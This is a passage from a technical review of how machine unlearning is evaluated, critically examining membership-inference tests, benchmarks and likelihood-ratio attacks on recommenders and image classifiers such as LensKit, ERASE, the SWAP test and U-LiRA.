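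Zozzle learns from counts of samples with and without each feature, so unlearning means subtracting the polluted samples from those counts. Unlearning one sample took under a second, while retraining took 26 hours. Afterwards, the selected features and their probabilities were the same as they would have been without the pollution, and the false positive rate returned to its original 0.5%. The match in features and probabilities is better evidence that unlearning worked than the detection rate is, because two detectors can catch the same share of malware and still classify individual files differently.

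The spam filter is the only system in the paper for which unlearning was incomplete. It groups similar posts and classifies the groups with a decision tree, built by an algorithm that cannot remove data. Cao and Yang switched to an algorithm that can update an existing tree, and gave it the polluted posts again with the opposite labels. The resulting filter agreed with the original, unpolluted one on 99.4% of test posts. The test set was a tenth of about 1.2 million Facebook posts, so the two filters disagreed on roughly 700. Cao and Yang attribute the incomplete recovery to the change of algorithm, which would produce a different tree even from identical data. That is plausible, but the experiment cannot separate this effect from remaining pollution. To do so, they would have had to build a tree from clean data with the new algorithm and compare it with the unlearned tree.

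Unlike LensKit, PJScan trains in repeated steps, and the sums it needs at each step depend on the result of the previous one. Cao and Yang subtract the deleted file's contribution and resume training from the old solution, which took 2.4 steps on average instead of 42. The method is exact if training always ends at the same solution, as it does for PJScan's type of model. For learners that can end at different solutions, Cao and Yang require that retraining could have started from the state where unlearning resumes, and they concede that some learners will not meet this condition. The PJScan data had only 65 files, half of them for testing, so an unchanged detection rate is weak evidence by itself.

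### Membership inference on recommenders

Cao and Yang could inspect LensKit's whole similarity table, but an outsider usually sees only a list of recommended items. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, built an attack for this situation. It infers whether a recommender used a person's data at all, not whether it used one particular rating. The attack works like this:

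1. The attacker describes every item by a short list of numbers, computed from a separate set of ratings.
2. For each person, the attacker averages the numbers of the items the person has rated or bought, does the same for the items the system recommends to that person, and subtracts one average from the other.
3. The attacker trains a shadow recommender on known users and fits a small neural network that separates members from non-members by this difference.
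4. The attacker applies the network to users of the real system.

The attack relies on a system recommending items close to a person's tastes if it has learned from that person's history. When the attacker knew the recommender's algorithm and had data from the same source, the AUC ranged from 0.775 to 0.998 across three datasets and three algorithms. When the attacker used the wrong algorithm, the AUC sometimes fell to chance. On Amazon music ratings, for instance, it was 0.494 when the attacker's shadow recommender used a neural network and the target used a simpler latent-factor model.

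Zhang and colleagues also tried shadow recommenders trained on data from a different source. The attack's AUC was below 0.6 in 45 of the 54 combinations, which contradicts their description of it as still strong in most cases. A tester with a poorly matched shadow recommender could therefore get a null result even if the system had deleted nothing.

High scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the recommender in these experiments gave members personal recommendations and gave all non-members the most popular items. The attack may therefore detect which kind of list a person receives, rather than a trace of that person's data in the model. Zhang and colleagues' proposed defence supports this reading. It gives non-members a random selection from a larger pool of popular items. Although it doesn't change the training data or the members' recommendations, it reduced the attack's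 performance by more than 12%, 33% or 41%, depending on the algorithm.

If a site erases a customer's history and starts showing her best-sellers, the attack will probably label her a non-member, even if her old purchases still influence what the site recommends to everyone else. The attack also can't test whether the site has deleted a single rating, because she is still a member afterward.

*Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys the research since then and raises similar doubts. Two people with the same tastes may get similar recommendations even if the system trained on only one of them, and popular items appear in everyone's lists. Many newer systems can also personalise recommendations for someone outside the training data from their recent activity. One later attack needs no shadow recommender. It compares a person's recommendations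 with the popular items that an empty account receives, but it fails if non-members also get personalised recommendations.

Attacks on single interactions come closer to what Cao and Yang tested. He and colleagues describe two, MINER and RecLiRA. MINER measures how far an item is from the person's recommended items, giving more weight to those near the top of the list. It needs a recommender built on a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how items are related, and it performs poorly when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. RecLiRA compares the recommender's confidence in a user-item pair with that of shadow models trained with and without the pair. Such a test is scored on whether the pair was in the training data, not on whether the person ever bought the item.

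### An attack that barely registers anything

A few years after the LensKit test, Xu, Sun and colleagues, in *Netflix and Forget* (2023), tried membership inference on a recommender after deletion. Their recommender uses matrix factorisation, with a list of numbers *x_u* for each user and *y_i* for each item. Training minimises

Σ *c_ui*(*p_ui* − *x_u* · *y_i*)² + *λ*(Σ‖*x_u*‖² + Σ‖*y_i*‖²)

where *p_ui* is the recorded preference of user *u* for item *i*, *c_ui* is the weight that training gives to that record, and *λ* limits the size of the numbers. The training method, alternating least squares, holds the items' numbers fixed while it solves for the users', then does the reverse, and repeats.

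To delete a record, Xu and colleagues set both *p_ui* and *c_ui* to zero and continue training from the existing model. The zero weight removes the record from the first sum, leaving the quantity that retraining would minimise. When they removed up to 60% of a million MovieLens ratings, the model typically settled within 10 passes, while retraining took 40 to 70.

The method minimises the same quantity as retraining but may not produce the same model. Several sets of numbers can fit the ratings about equally well, and in practice developers stop training early, so the result depends on the starting point. LensKit's similarities have only one correct value for given data, so Cao and Yang could simply compare two tables. Xu and colleagues could not make such a comparison, so an attack is more useful in their case than it was for LensKit.

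Their attack uses the model's predicted values to try to separate the removed ratings from those that remain. The usual attack instead separates removed records from records never used in training. Both groups here are randomly chosen from the original model's training ratings, so the attack should do no better than chance on that model, and a successful deletion could even raise its accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the attack's score on the unlearned model with its score on a retrained model, rather than requiring a low score.

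The two scores were almost the same, which is consistent with excellent unlearning. But the attack's accuracy also hardly changed when Xu and colleagues varied how long they had trained the original model. They could produce a difference of even 2% only with certain amounts of deletion and training. An attack whose accuracy barely depends on how much a model has learned cannot show whether the model has forgotten, so Xu and colleagues are right not to conclude that their method is completely private.

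This is probably because Cao and Yang removed ratings at random. A good recommender predicts missing ratings well, so it gives a rating much the same value whether or not it trained on that rating. The attacker sees only that one value, and small differences between training runs hide the little it reveals about whether the rating was in the training data.

Xu and colleagues tried to reduce this noise by also subtracting the attack's accuracy on the original model, which was trained on the same split of the data. As they define it, the measure is not zero when unlearning matches retraining, so only its rise or fall is meaningful. On 100,000 ratings, it showed that vulnerability rose with more training and fell as unlearning went on, trends that the plain accuracy had hidden. But it was not very sensitive to small deletions, which are the kind users ask for, and on a million ratings it lost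 sensitivity again.

### Measuring what a deletion changes

Most research on recommenders does not test deletion with an attack of this kind. Li, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning*, find four meanings of "complete" unlearning in the literature. The strictest requires retraining, while the others require parameters close to those of a retrained model, behaviour similar to that model's, or resistance to attackers who try to recover the deleted data. According to the survey, most studies compare recommendation quality, partly because a large recommender has too many parameters to compare directly. Some follow Cao and Yang's pollution tests by reversing some of the training labels, unlearning the altered records and checking whether the recommendations improve.

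A common behavioural test requires an unlearned model to predict poorly on the forget set and well on the retain set. Experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest a problem with this test. If a user has rated dozens of crime films highly and deletes one of those ratings, a retrained model will probably still predict that she likes the film. A model that predicts she hates it is not in the state it would have been in without her rating, and the odd prediction may reveal that she deleted something.

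In their survey, Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the removal of a single interaction. The model may relearn the deleted information from other people's ratings, so the deletion may change its accuracy and parameters very little. In other cases, one rating has a large effect on a few recommendations. They suggest that removing one record may be meaningful only as a property of the algorithm, with no measurable difference in the finished model. The LensKit test shows that this is not true of every recommender, because one added rating changed the similarity table enough for an attacker to identify the rating.

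In *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) reject membership inference as a measure of unlearning. They argue that a successful attack indicates failed unlearning, but an unsuccessful one is "inconclusive" because it depends on the attacker's strength. They also choose not to measure the distance between an unlearned and a retrained model. Their benchmark instead measures practical effects in two situations and compares them with a retrained model in each.

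In one scenario, users ask the system to forget sensitive purchases, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction or meat for someone who has become vegetarian. The benchmark counts how many of these users still find such an item among their top recommendations. In the other scenario, spammers have added fake clicks to promote certain products, and the benchmark measures how well recommendation quality recovers. Requests arrive one after another, as they would at a real company, with each covering one user for sensitive items or 256 spam accounts for fake clicks.

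Lubitzsch and colleagues tested seven approximate unlearning methods on nine datasets and nine types of recommender, though not every method works with every recommender. In most experiments at least one method matched retraining, but the results varied widely. On purchases from the grocery service Instacart, all six methods that produced a result left the share of users who still received sensitive items 23 to 52 percentage points higher than retraining did. On one set of online-shopping clicks, a method that adds random noise to the parameters and then continues training reduced recommendation quality by 99.9% compared with retraining. Another method matched retraining almost exactly on the same data.

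Lubitzsch, Ovcharenko and colleagues had reported more encouraging results in an earlier study by the same group, *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025). They found that models that learn from the order of purchases could forget sensitive items through many small requests, each within several seconds. The larger benchmark suggests that this depends heavily on the dataset and the type of model.

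Speed matters because companies do not delete data from their models at once. Team leaders at European companies with millions of users told Lubitzsch and colleagues that deletion requests take effect only at the next weekly or monthly retraining, which can take a day. The researchers therefore looked for methods a thousand times faster than retraining and nearly as effective, but found that most did not meet that standard.

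Someone who has given up drinking may care more about the recommendations than about traces in a model's parameters, and the benchmark measures what matters to that person. A good score is weaker evidence that the data has gone, because a site could get a perfect score on sensitive items by leaving the model unchanged and filtering alcohol out of the recommendations. The benchmark also counts it as a success when a method produces fewer sensitive recommendations than retraining does. On Amazon food reviews, one method reduced the share of affected users to 18 percentage points below that of the retrained model. That may please the users, but such a large gap shows that the method did more than remove the influence of their purchases.

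## Tests that apply one attack rule to all removed records

Most papers on approximate unlearning test image classifiers, usually with a *population attack*, which applies the same decision rule to every record. For example, the rule might label a photograph a member of the training data if the model's error on it is below 0.3. These attacks take little compute because the tester sets the rule only once, but they don't account for some photographs being harder to classify than others. A model may have an error of 0.1 on a clear photograph of a lorry that wasn't in its training data and 0.8 on a blurred photograph of a cat that was, and the rule would mislabel both. Attacks fitted to single records avoid this problem but take much more compute.

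### Setting the rule

A classifier gives each class a probability, and the simplest attacks reduce these probabilities to one number. The *loss* is usually −log *p_y*, where *p_y* is the probability of the correct class. *Confidence* is the highest probability, whichever class it belongs to. *Entropy*, −Σ *p_i* log *p_i*, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Models tend to have lower loss, higher confidence and lower entropy on their training records, so the tester chooses one of these measures and a cut-off. Confidence and entropy do not require the correct label, but they can mislead when the prediction is wrong. If a model labels a cat as a dog with 98% probability, its confidence is high and its entropy is low, although its loss is at least 3.9.

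A second approach trains a small classifier on the outputs of shadow models that have not undergone unlearning, then applies the classifier to the unlearned model.

The third approach needs no shadow models. The tester computes the unlearned model's losses on the forget set and on held-out records, fits a classifier to some of these losses, and checks whether it can tell the two sets apart on the rest. This classifier can learn that removed records have unusually high loss, which a rule learned from shadow models would miss. However, a simple classifier that uses only the loss places a single cut-off, so it would barely separate the two sets if half the removed records had unusually low loss and half had unusually high loss.

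### A protocol from 2026

Partohaghighi, Marcia and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Roughness-Informed Machine Unlearning*, used a shadow model to test their own unlearning method, SRAGU. The method concentrates its changes on parameters that strongly affect the loss on the forget set, but holds back in layers that it rates as unstable. They removed 10% of the training photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, from an image-recognition network called ResNet-18. The attack had six steps:

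1. Train one shadow model on separate data, with the same design and training recipe as the real model.
2. Compute four numbers for each photograph in the shadow model's training and test data: the loss, the confidence, the entropy and the gap between the two highest probabilities.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the four numbers into a probability of membership.
4. Apply it to the unlearned model's outputs for 5,000 removed and 5,000 held-out photographs, without telling the attacker which are which.
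5. Compute the AUC, and the true positive rate at the cut-off where the false positive rate is 1%.
6. Repeat everything with five random seeds and average the results.

They chose the forget set at random, from a single class, or by taking the photographs that seemed to influence training most. The table shows the random and high-influence results for some of the methods.

| Method | AUC, random | True positives at 1% false positives, random | AUC, high influence | True positives at 1% false positives, high influence |
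|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.501 | 1.2% | 0.504 | 1.5% |
| SRAGU | 0.522 | 8.2% | 0.554 | 11.3% |
| SalUn | 0.576 | 14.5% | 0.689 | 26.5% |
| SCRUB | 0.589 | 15.6% | 0.712 | 27.8% |
| SISA | 0.612 | 17.8% | 0.745 | 31.2% |

Partohaghighi and colleagues describe SRAGU as approaching retraining, which is true of its AUC but not of its true positive rate. With 5,000 photographs in each group, a rate of 8.2% means the attack finds 410 removed photographs. It also wrongly labels 50 held-out ones as members, so about nine in ten of its "member" labels are right. On the retrained model, it would find about 60 removed photographs.

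The results do not include the attack's AUC on the original model, so the test has no positive control. If that AUC was 0.59, SCRUB removed none of the signal on the random forget set, and if it was 0.9, SCRUB removed most of it.

The AUC of 0.612 for SISA is also suspicious. SISA is the exact unlearning method that retrains only the shards containing removed records. With thousands of records removed at random, practically every shard would need retraining, so the AUC should be about 0.5. The implementation or the test may contain an error. Elsewhere, the paper reports a distance of 0.112 between the retrained CIFAR-10 model and itself, which should be zero by definition. Small differences between methods in this paper are therefore weak evidence.

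### Why 50% can be the wrong target

An attack on a retrained model can score well above 50% when the removed and held-out records differ, as with one person's dark and blurred photographs. The same happens when a developer removes a whole class, such as every cat in CIFAR-10. The retrained model has high loss on all the removed photographs, so an attack can easily tell them from held-out photographs of all ten classes. The tester can avoid this by comparing removed cats with held-out cats. Partohaghighi and colleagues probably did so in their single-class test, since the AUC on their retrained model was 0.503, but they do not say so.

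Some papers also use success rates for which 50% is not the natural baseline. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a confidence attack with a success rate of 30% on a retrained model, even though the forget set was random. A reader who expected 50% would have misjudged every method in the comparison.

A single attack rule can also miss unlearning that goes too far. Suppose a model's loss is about 0.1 on retained records and 0.5 on held-out ones, and an aggressive unlearning procedure raises it to 3 on the removed records. A classifier fitted to shadow models associates low loss with membership, so it labels almost none of the removed records as members. Its true positive rate is close to zero and its AUC is far below 0.5. Yet anyone who looks for high loss instead can pick out the removed records almost perfectly and learn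 whose data the developer deleted.

Partohaghighi and colleagues treat a lower AUC as better, which would reward this outcome. It is safer to aim for the retrained model's score and count a deviation in either direction as a failure.

### Swapping the removed and held-out records

Even subtracting the retrained model's score can hide a failure, as Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, show with a toy example. An attack examines a retrained model and gives six records, A to F, probabilities of 0.7, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8 of being in the forget set. It labels a record "removed" if the probability is at least 0.5. Two faulty unlearning methods leave traces that raise the probability of each removed record, one by 0.1 and the other by 0.2. The attack's accuracy depends on which three records were in the forget set:

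| Forget set | Retraining | Smaller trace (+0.1) | Larger trace (+0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| D, E, F | 67% | 67% | 67% |

If the forget set is D, E and F, all three models get the same score, so subtracting the retrained model's score reveals neither fault. If it is A, B and C, the method with the smaller trace scores exactly 50% and looks perfect. Averaging the two rows gives 50%, 58% and 67%, which ranks the methods correctly.

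Tu and colleagues build this averaging into a version of Hayes and colleagues' guessing game. They score the game with a measure from cryptography, where researchers judge a system's security by how well an adversary can tell two situations apart. The tester splits a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a held-out set, with the last two the same size. The attacker receives the unlearned model and some records, either all from the forget set or all from the held-out set, and guesses which set they came from.

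The attacker's *advantage* is

Adv = | average over all splits of [P("removed" given forget-set records) − P("removed" given held-out records)] |

An advantage of 0 means the attacker learns nothing, and 1 means the attacker is always right or always wrong. Because the advantage is an absolute value, an attacker who is reliably wrong also counts as successful, so the measure can detect excessive removal. *Unlearning Quality* is 1 minus the largest advantage any efficient attacker can achieve.

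The attacker's advantage against a retrained model is exactly zero, however biased the attack is. Every split has a mirror image in which the forget and held-out sets are swapped. A retrained model depends only on the retain set, so it has the same distribution in both splits. A tendency to call record A "removed" therefore helps the attacker in one split and hurts equally in the other.

The measure also connects to *certified removal*, a mathematical guarantee that the unlearned model is hard to distinguish from a retrained one. For any set of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces one of them is at most *e^ε* times the chance that retraining does, plus *δ*, and the same holds the other way round. Tu and colleagues prove that the advantage is then at most

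2 × (1 − (2 − 2*δ*)/(*e^ε* + 1))

With *ε* = 0.3 and a tiny *δ*, this limit is about 0.30. Once *ε* exceeds about 1.1, the limit is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Tu and colleagues tested a certified method on a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s. The measured advantage was far below the theoretical limits, at 0.003 for *ε* = 0.3 and 0.010 for *ε* = 0.8, compared with 0.002 for retraining.

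Training models for every possible split is impractical, so the practical version, the *SWAP test*, uses one split and its reverse. The tester trains one model with the forget set and another with the held-out set in its place, applies unlearning to each, and averages the two differences before taking the absolute value. The biases still cancel when the unlearning method is retraining. Two unrelated random splits would not work, because an attacker could memorise records that were in the forget set both times and win without looking at the model.

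Because this test needs a second original model, it is suited to evaluating an unlearning algorithm in the laboratory, not to checking one deletion from a deployed model. The guarantee also assumes random forget sets, so it does not cover deleting a whole class or everything that one person uploaded.

Tu and colleagues ran the SWAP test on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the training data removed, using a shadow-model attack and three simpler rules. Some of their results are below, alongside the raw AUC.

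| Method | Unlearning Quality | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.993 | 0.512 |
| SSD | 0.888 | 0.756 |
| Fisher forgetting | 0.709 | 0.675 |
| SalUn | 0.689 | 0.732 |
| NegGrad | 0.628 | 0.701 |
| No unlearning | 0.587 | 0.620 |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.576 | 0.752 |

The row for no unlearning is the positive control. Its quality score is 0.587 even though nothing was unlearned, a result Tu and colleagues attribute partly to weak attacks. SSD, which shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set, closes about three quarters of the gap between that score and the score for retraining.

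The AUC ranking differs mainly in two rows. It places doing nothing above every approximate method and drops SSD from second place to last. Tu and colleagues see this as a weakness of AUC, but the retrained model's AUC of 0.512 suggests that the attack had little bias on these data, so SSD's 0.756 is hard to dismiss. An attack with that AUC must have some cut-off at which its true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by at least 0.30. If this held in both halves of the swap, SSD's quality could be no higher than about 0.70. The theoretical measure would include an attacker who uses the best cut-off, but the practical test relies on whatever cut-offs its few attacks use.

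In further experiments, the ranking of methods stayed mostly the same across network sizes and datasets, although SSD fell from first to third when the forget set grew to 40% of the training data. All the approximate methods scored between 0.976 and 0.998 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Tu and colleagues conclude that it is the easiest dataset to unlearn. But those results don't include a score for no unlearning, so the attacks may have been unable to find MNIST records even before unlearning. Similarly, when they trained CIFAR-10 models with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, quality was between 0.93 and 0.97 even without unlearning.

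### Attacks that fail on the original model

Experiments on image generators show that a null result can mean little without a positive control. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) removed the digit 1 from an MNIST model, men from a model of celebrity faces (CelebA), and golden retrievers from a much larger model trained on the ImageNet photo collection. Their method continues training on the retain set but adds a penalty proportional to cos²*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the direction in parameter space that changes the loss on the retain set fastest and the direction that changes the loss on the forget set fastest. When these directions are at right angles, a small step that improves the model on the retain set barely changes its loss on the forget set.

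Mandal and Gottwald then ran an attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership, comparing training images with validation images of the same class. These are the AUCs:

| Images | Original model | After UNO |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 (removed) | 0.484 | 0.480 |
| Other digits (retained) | 0.534 | 0.504 |
| Men (removed) | 0.502 | 0.503 |
| Women (retained) | 0.497 | 0.497 |
| Golden retrievers (removed) | 0.544 | 0.544 |
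| Labradors (retained) | 0.556 | 0.557 |

The attack clearly worked on the original model for only one group, the retained digits. The figures for dogs look higher, but they come from only 50 images on each side, and the 95% interval for golden retrievers runs from 0.424 to 0.655. Since the attack could not reliably find any of the removed classes before unlearning, its failure afterwards is hardly evidence of deletion. Mandal and Gottwald draw the more modest conclusion that unlearning did not make the models more vulnerable to this attack.

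UNO kept training on the retained digits, yet the attack's AUC on them fell from 0.534 to 0.504. On a forget set, the same drop would look like successful unlearning. Attacking the retained records in the unlearned model is therefore a useful extra check. If the attack can no longer detect records that are certainly still in use, its failure to detect the removed ones is not evidence that they were unlearned.

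Mandal and Gottwald also tried a *relearning attack*. They trained each unlearned model on 20 images of the removed class for 50 steps and measured how far the class returned in the model's generated images. They divided this by the result for a model that had never seen the class. For UNO, the ratio was 0.27 for the digit 1 but 1.36 for men. All four methods tested on faces had ratios above 1.3, which suggests that the models still held some information about male faces even though the membership attack had detected none.

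Each ratio comes from a single run with 128 generated images and measures knowledge of a class rather than of individual photographs. A low ratio can also result from damage to the model. One method that only raised the loss on the forget set had a ratio of zero for the digit 1, but its model could no longer generate recognisable digits of any kind.

### Are removed records a third kind?

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SMI*, object to training an attack on members and non-members and then applying it to removed records. Training fits the model to members but not to non-members, while unlearning often pushes the model away from the removed records. They conclude that removed records are a third category that the attack was not trained on, so its failure to classify them as members does not show that the model has forgotten them.

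The objection holds for methods that raise the loss, as the example of excessive removal shows. It does not apply to retraining, because the removed records are then ordinary non-members. It also does not apply equally to all approximate methods, since some only continue training on the retain set.

Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the mismatch is unavoidable. They show that the attack's error on removed records is at most the sum of its error on its own training examples, a term that shrinks with more data, and

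√(½ *D*∞(*F_t* ‖ *F_u*))

where *F_t* is the distribution of the examples that the attack trained on, *F_u* is the distribution of the removed records, and *D*∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two. But an upper limit on the error cannot prove that the error occurs. The extra term is also positive after perfect unlearning, because *F_t* mixes members and non-members while the removed records then look only like non-members. The formula therefore does not establish that removed records form a third kind.

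Their alternative sits awkwardly with their own objection. SMI takes features from inside the network, such as the numbers in one of its layers, and models the removed records as a mixture:

*F_u* ≈ (1 − *ρ*)*F_m* + *ρF_n*

Here *F_m* and *F_n* are the distributions of the features for members and non-members, and *ρ* is the estimated share of forgetting, between 0 and 1. One version chooses the *ρ* that best reproduces how the features vary together. Another, SMI-M, compares the distributions using a measure of similarity between records.

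A mixture of members and non-members would describe removed records poorly if they were a third kind. Suppose the feature is the loss, with an average of 0.1 for members, 0.5 for non-members and 3 for removed records. A method that matches averages would set *ρ* = 1 and report complete forgetting, although the removed records are easy to spot. A *ρ* of 0.8 is also ambiguous, because it could mean that every record is mostly forgotten or that a fifth of them are untouched.

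Sun and colleagues compare SMI with seven other methods on models retrained without the forget set, for which the correct estimate of forgetting is 100%. In the six settings they highlight, SMI-M's estimates range from 89.8% to 94.0%, closer to 100% than those of any other method. But a method that always returned 100% would score best in this comparison. A better test would include models with known amounts of forgetting, starting with the original model, for which the estimate should be zero.

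They also applied SMI-M to three approximate methods. Its estimates were 62% to 78% for SCRUB, 55% to 69% for continued training on the retain set, and 33% to 45% for a method that adds noise. The true amounts are unknown, so these estimates are best compared with the roughly 90% to 94% for retraining. SMI-M's clear benefit is speed. It took about four seconds in their test, while training one shadow model took 41 minutes.

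### Testing a whole group at once

An attacker may know that a group of records was either all in the training data or all outside it, for instance because a web scraper would have collected every photograph on a page. Tu and colleagues' game lets such an attacker examine many records before guessing, but they knew of no existing attack that does so. The 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues works on such groups. It needs only some records known to be in the training data and some known to be outside it, with no retrained model or shadow models.

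Their idea is that training ties a model's outputs for its training records together, because each record helps to shape the parameters that process the others. To look for this, they do the following:

1. Run a group of removed records through the model and split them at random into two halves.
2. Pair the records in one half with those in the other and compute a measure of statistical dependence between the halves' outputs. Reshuffle the pairs 200 times to get 200 values.
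3. Do the same for a group of retained records and a group of held-out ones.
4. Count the unlearning as successful if the values for the removed group are closer to those for the held-out group.

The measure is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion,

HSIC = Tr(*KHLH*)/(*n* − 1)²

where *n* is the number of pairs, *K* and *L* are tables of the similarities between records within each half, and *H* subtracts the averages. Tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries.

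Because the pairing is random, the test may not measure what Zhang and colleagues intend. Averaged over all possible pairings, HSIC equals *s*₁*s*₂/(*n* − 1)³, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are each *n* × (1 − the average similarity) for one half. This averaged HSIC depends only on how widely the outputs are spread within each half, not on links between particular records. Perhaps the test works because training separates the classes more for training records than for new ones. That would be a usable signal, but general damage to the model could also change the spread. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test may confuse unlearning with other kinds of forgetting.

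On CIFAR-10 models retrained without 10% of the data, the test distinguished groups of 1,000 training records from groups of removed ones with an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. With groups of 400, the score was 0.88. On a simpler network using the same data, the test scored only 0.66 with groups of 1,000, so it does not suit every model.

Zhang and colleagues then applied the test to four approximate methods. They also gave each unlearned model groups whose status they knew, and the last column shows how well the test classified those groups.

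| Method | Accuracy on removed records | Confidence attack's success rate | Removed groups judged "not in training" | F1 on known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94% | 0.95 |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83% | 0.91 |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 52% | 0.86 |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4% | 0.90 |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 54% | 0.59 |

Unroll gets the same score as retraining under the confidence attack, but the group test classifies almost all of its removed groups as still in the training data. That result is credible because the test could still recognise known groups in the same model, with an F1 of 0.90. For Sparsity the F1 is only 0.59, so the 54% is close to meaningless.

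Plain accuracy suggests that Unroll fails, although Zhang and colleagues argue that existing measures would have passed it. Unroll's model correctly classifies 99.2% of the removed photographs, compared with 93.3% for the retrained model. The model unlearned with random labels correctly classifies 98.6%, so the group test's favourable result for that method may overstate how well it unlearns.

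## Tests that fit a separate attack to each record

A population attack can miss a strong trace even when every removed record has one. Suppose an attacker scores each record using the model's output. Record A scores about 3 on average on models that learned and then unlearned it, and about 1 on models that never trained on it. For record B, the two averages are swapped. Training is random, so scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5.

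After unlearning, A's scores lie near 3 and B's near 1, while in models that never saw the records the positions are reversed. If the attacker pools the two records, half of the scores lie near 3 and half near 1 in both cases, so no single rule does better than guessing. With a rule for each record, the attacker labels A "removed" if its score is above 2 and B "removed" if its score is below 2. The threshold is two standard deviations from the center of each group of scores, so each rule is right about 97.7% of the time. A resembles a record that the procedure only partly removed, B resembles one whose removal went too far, and both patterns can occur in one model.

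A *per-example attack* fits a separate rule to each record. This is difficult because finding out how a particular record scores in each case takes many shadow models.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Most per-example tests of unlearning build on LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack. Carlini, Chien and colleagues designed it for ordinary models in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), after finding a weakness in the simple loss attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the loss attack had a balanced accuracy of 60%. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as the most likely members of the training set, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. Low loss often means only that a photograph is easy to classify, so the attack could identify non-members with confidence, but not members.

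LiRA compares each photograph with its own past results:

1. Train many shadow models, each on a random half of the available data. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 for CIFAR-10, so each photograph had 128 "in" models that trained on it and 128 "out" models that did not. The same 256 models serve every photograph.
2. Take the probability *p* that each shadow model gives to the photograph's correct class and apply the logit transform, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
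3. Fit a Gaussian, or bell curve, to the "in" scores and another to the "out" scores. This gives a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ* for each.
4. Compute the photograph's score *s* on the model under attack, and divide the height of the "in" curve at *s* by the height of the "out" curve:

   Λ = *N*(*s*; *μ*_in, *σ*_in²) / *N*(*s*; *μ*_out, *σ*_out²)

5. Label the photograph a member if Λ is above a cut-off, which depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts.

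The logit transform spreads out probabilities that bunch up near 0 or 1. For example, 0.99 and 0.999 become 4.6 and 6.9. The transformed scores roughly follow a bell curve, so a few shadow models are enough to describe them. Carlini and colleagues needed 400 times fewer models to match an earlier attack that did not assume a bell curve. The ratio in step 4 comes from a theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the two curves are correct, no other test based on the same score identifies more members at the same false positive rate.

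On CIFAR-10, LiRA's balanced accuracy was 63.8%, not much better than the loss attack's 59.4%. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members and the loss attack found almost none.

### Adding unlearning to the shadow models

Hayes and colleagues created U-LiRA, which adapts LiRA to unlearning by changing the "in" models. Each "in" model trains on the record and then unlearns it with the procedure under test, while each "out" model trains without the record. U-LiRA keeps LiRA's transform, fitted curves and likelihood ratio.

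For record A, the "unlearned" curve is centred on 3 and the "never trained" curve on 1. If the model under test gives A's correct class a probability of 0.917, A's score is 2.4. At that score, the "unlearned" curve is about 24.5 times as high as the "never trained" curve, so U-LiRA calculates a probability of 24.5/25.5, or 96%, that the model trained on A and unlearned it. U-LiRA labels a record a member whenever this probability is above 50%.

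The "in" models have gone through unlearning, so the attack can detect whatever trace the procedure leaves, including unusually high loss. Sun and colleagues' objection to attacks fitted only to ordinary members and non-members therefore does not apply to U-LiRA. *WARP* (2025) uses U-LiRA to measure the leakage of individual records and calls it an adaptive attack because its shadow models use the same unlearning algorithm and settings as the audited model.

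### 10,240 unlearned image classifiers

Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs. For each network they drew 40 forget sets of 200 photographs from one class and ran each unlearning procedure on every set, giving 10,240 unlearned models per procedure. They used half of these as shadow models and half as targets.

The researchers compared U-LiRA with the best population attack they could find, a classifier fitted to the target model's own outputs. This comparison favoured the population attack, because U-LiRA has to learn from other models. Before unlearning, both attacks had an accuracy above 78%, which is a good positive control.

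The two strongest unlearning methods were SCRUB and Sparsity. SCRUB pushes the model's predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Sparsity continues training on the retain set with a penalty that drives many parameters to zero. After either method, the population attack's accuracy was below 55%, which looks close to guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's.

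That changes the conclusion from "nearly gone" to "partly gone". Even when tripled, an advantage of less than five percentage points gives an accuracy below 65%, so these methods had removed roughly half of the original signal or more. The networks were also easy to attack. They trained on half of the data without the usual random shifts and flips of the photographs, and classified only 73% of test photographs correctly. Models that fit their training data much better than new data tend to leak more. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a strong relationship between LiRA's success and the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. Both attacks would probably have been less successful against a better-trained network.

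The averages also hide differences between photographs. Under every method, some removed photographs were easier to identify after unlearning than before. The same deletion request can also pass or fail the test by chance. For one photograph, Hayes and colleagues produced 100 unlearned models that differed only in the order of the training data, and U-LiRA missed the photograph in ten of them.

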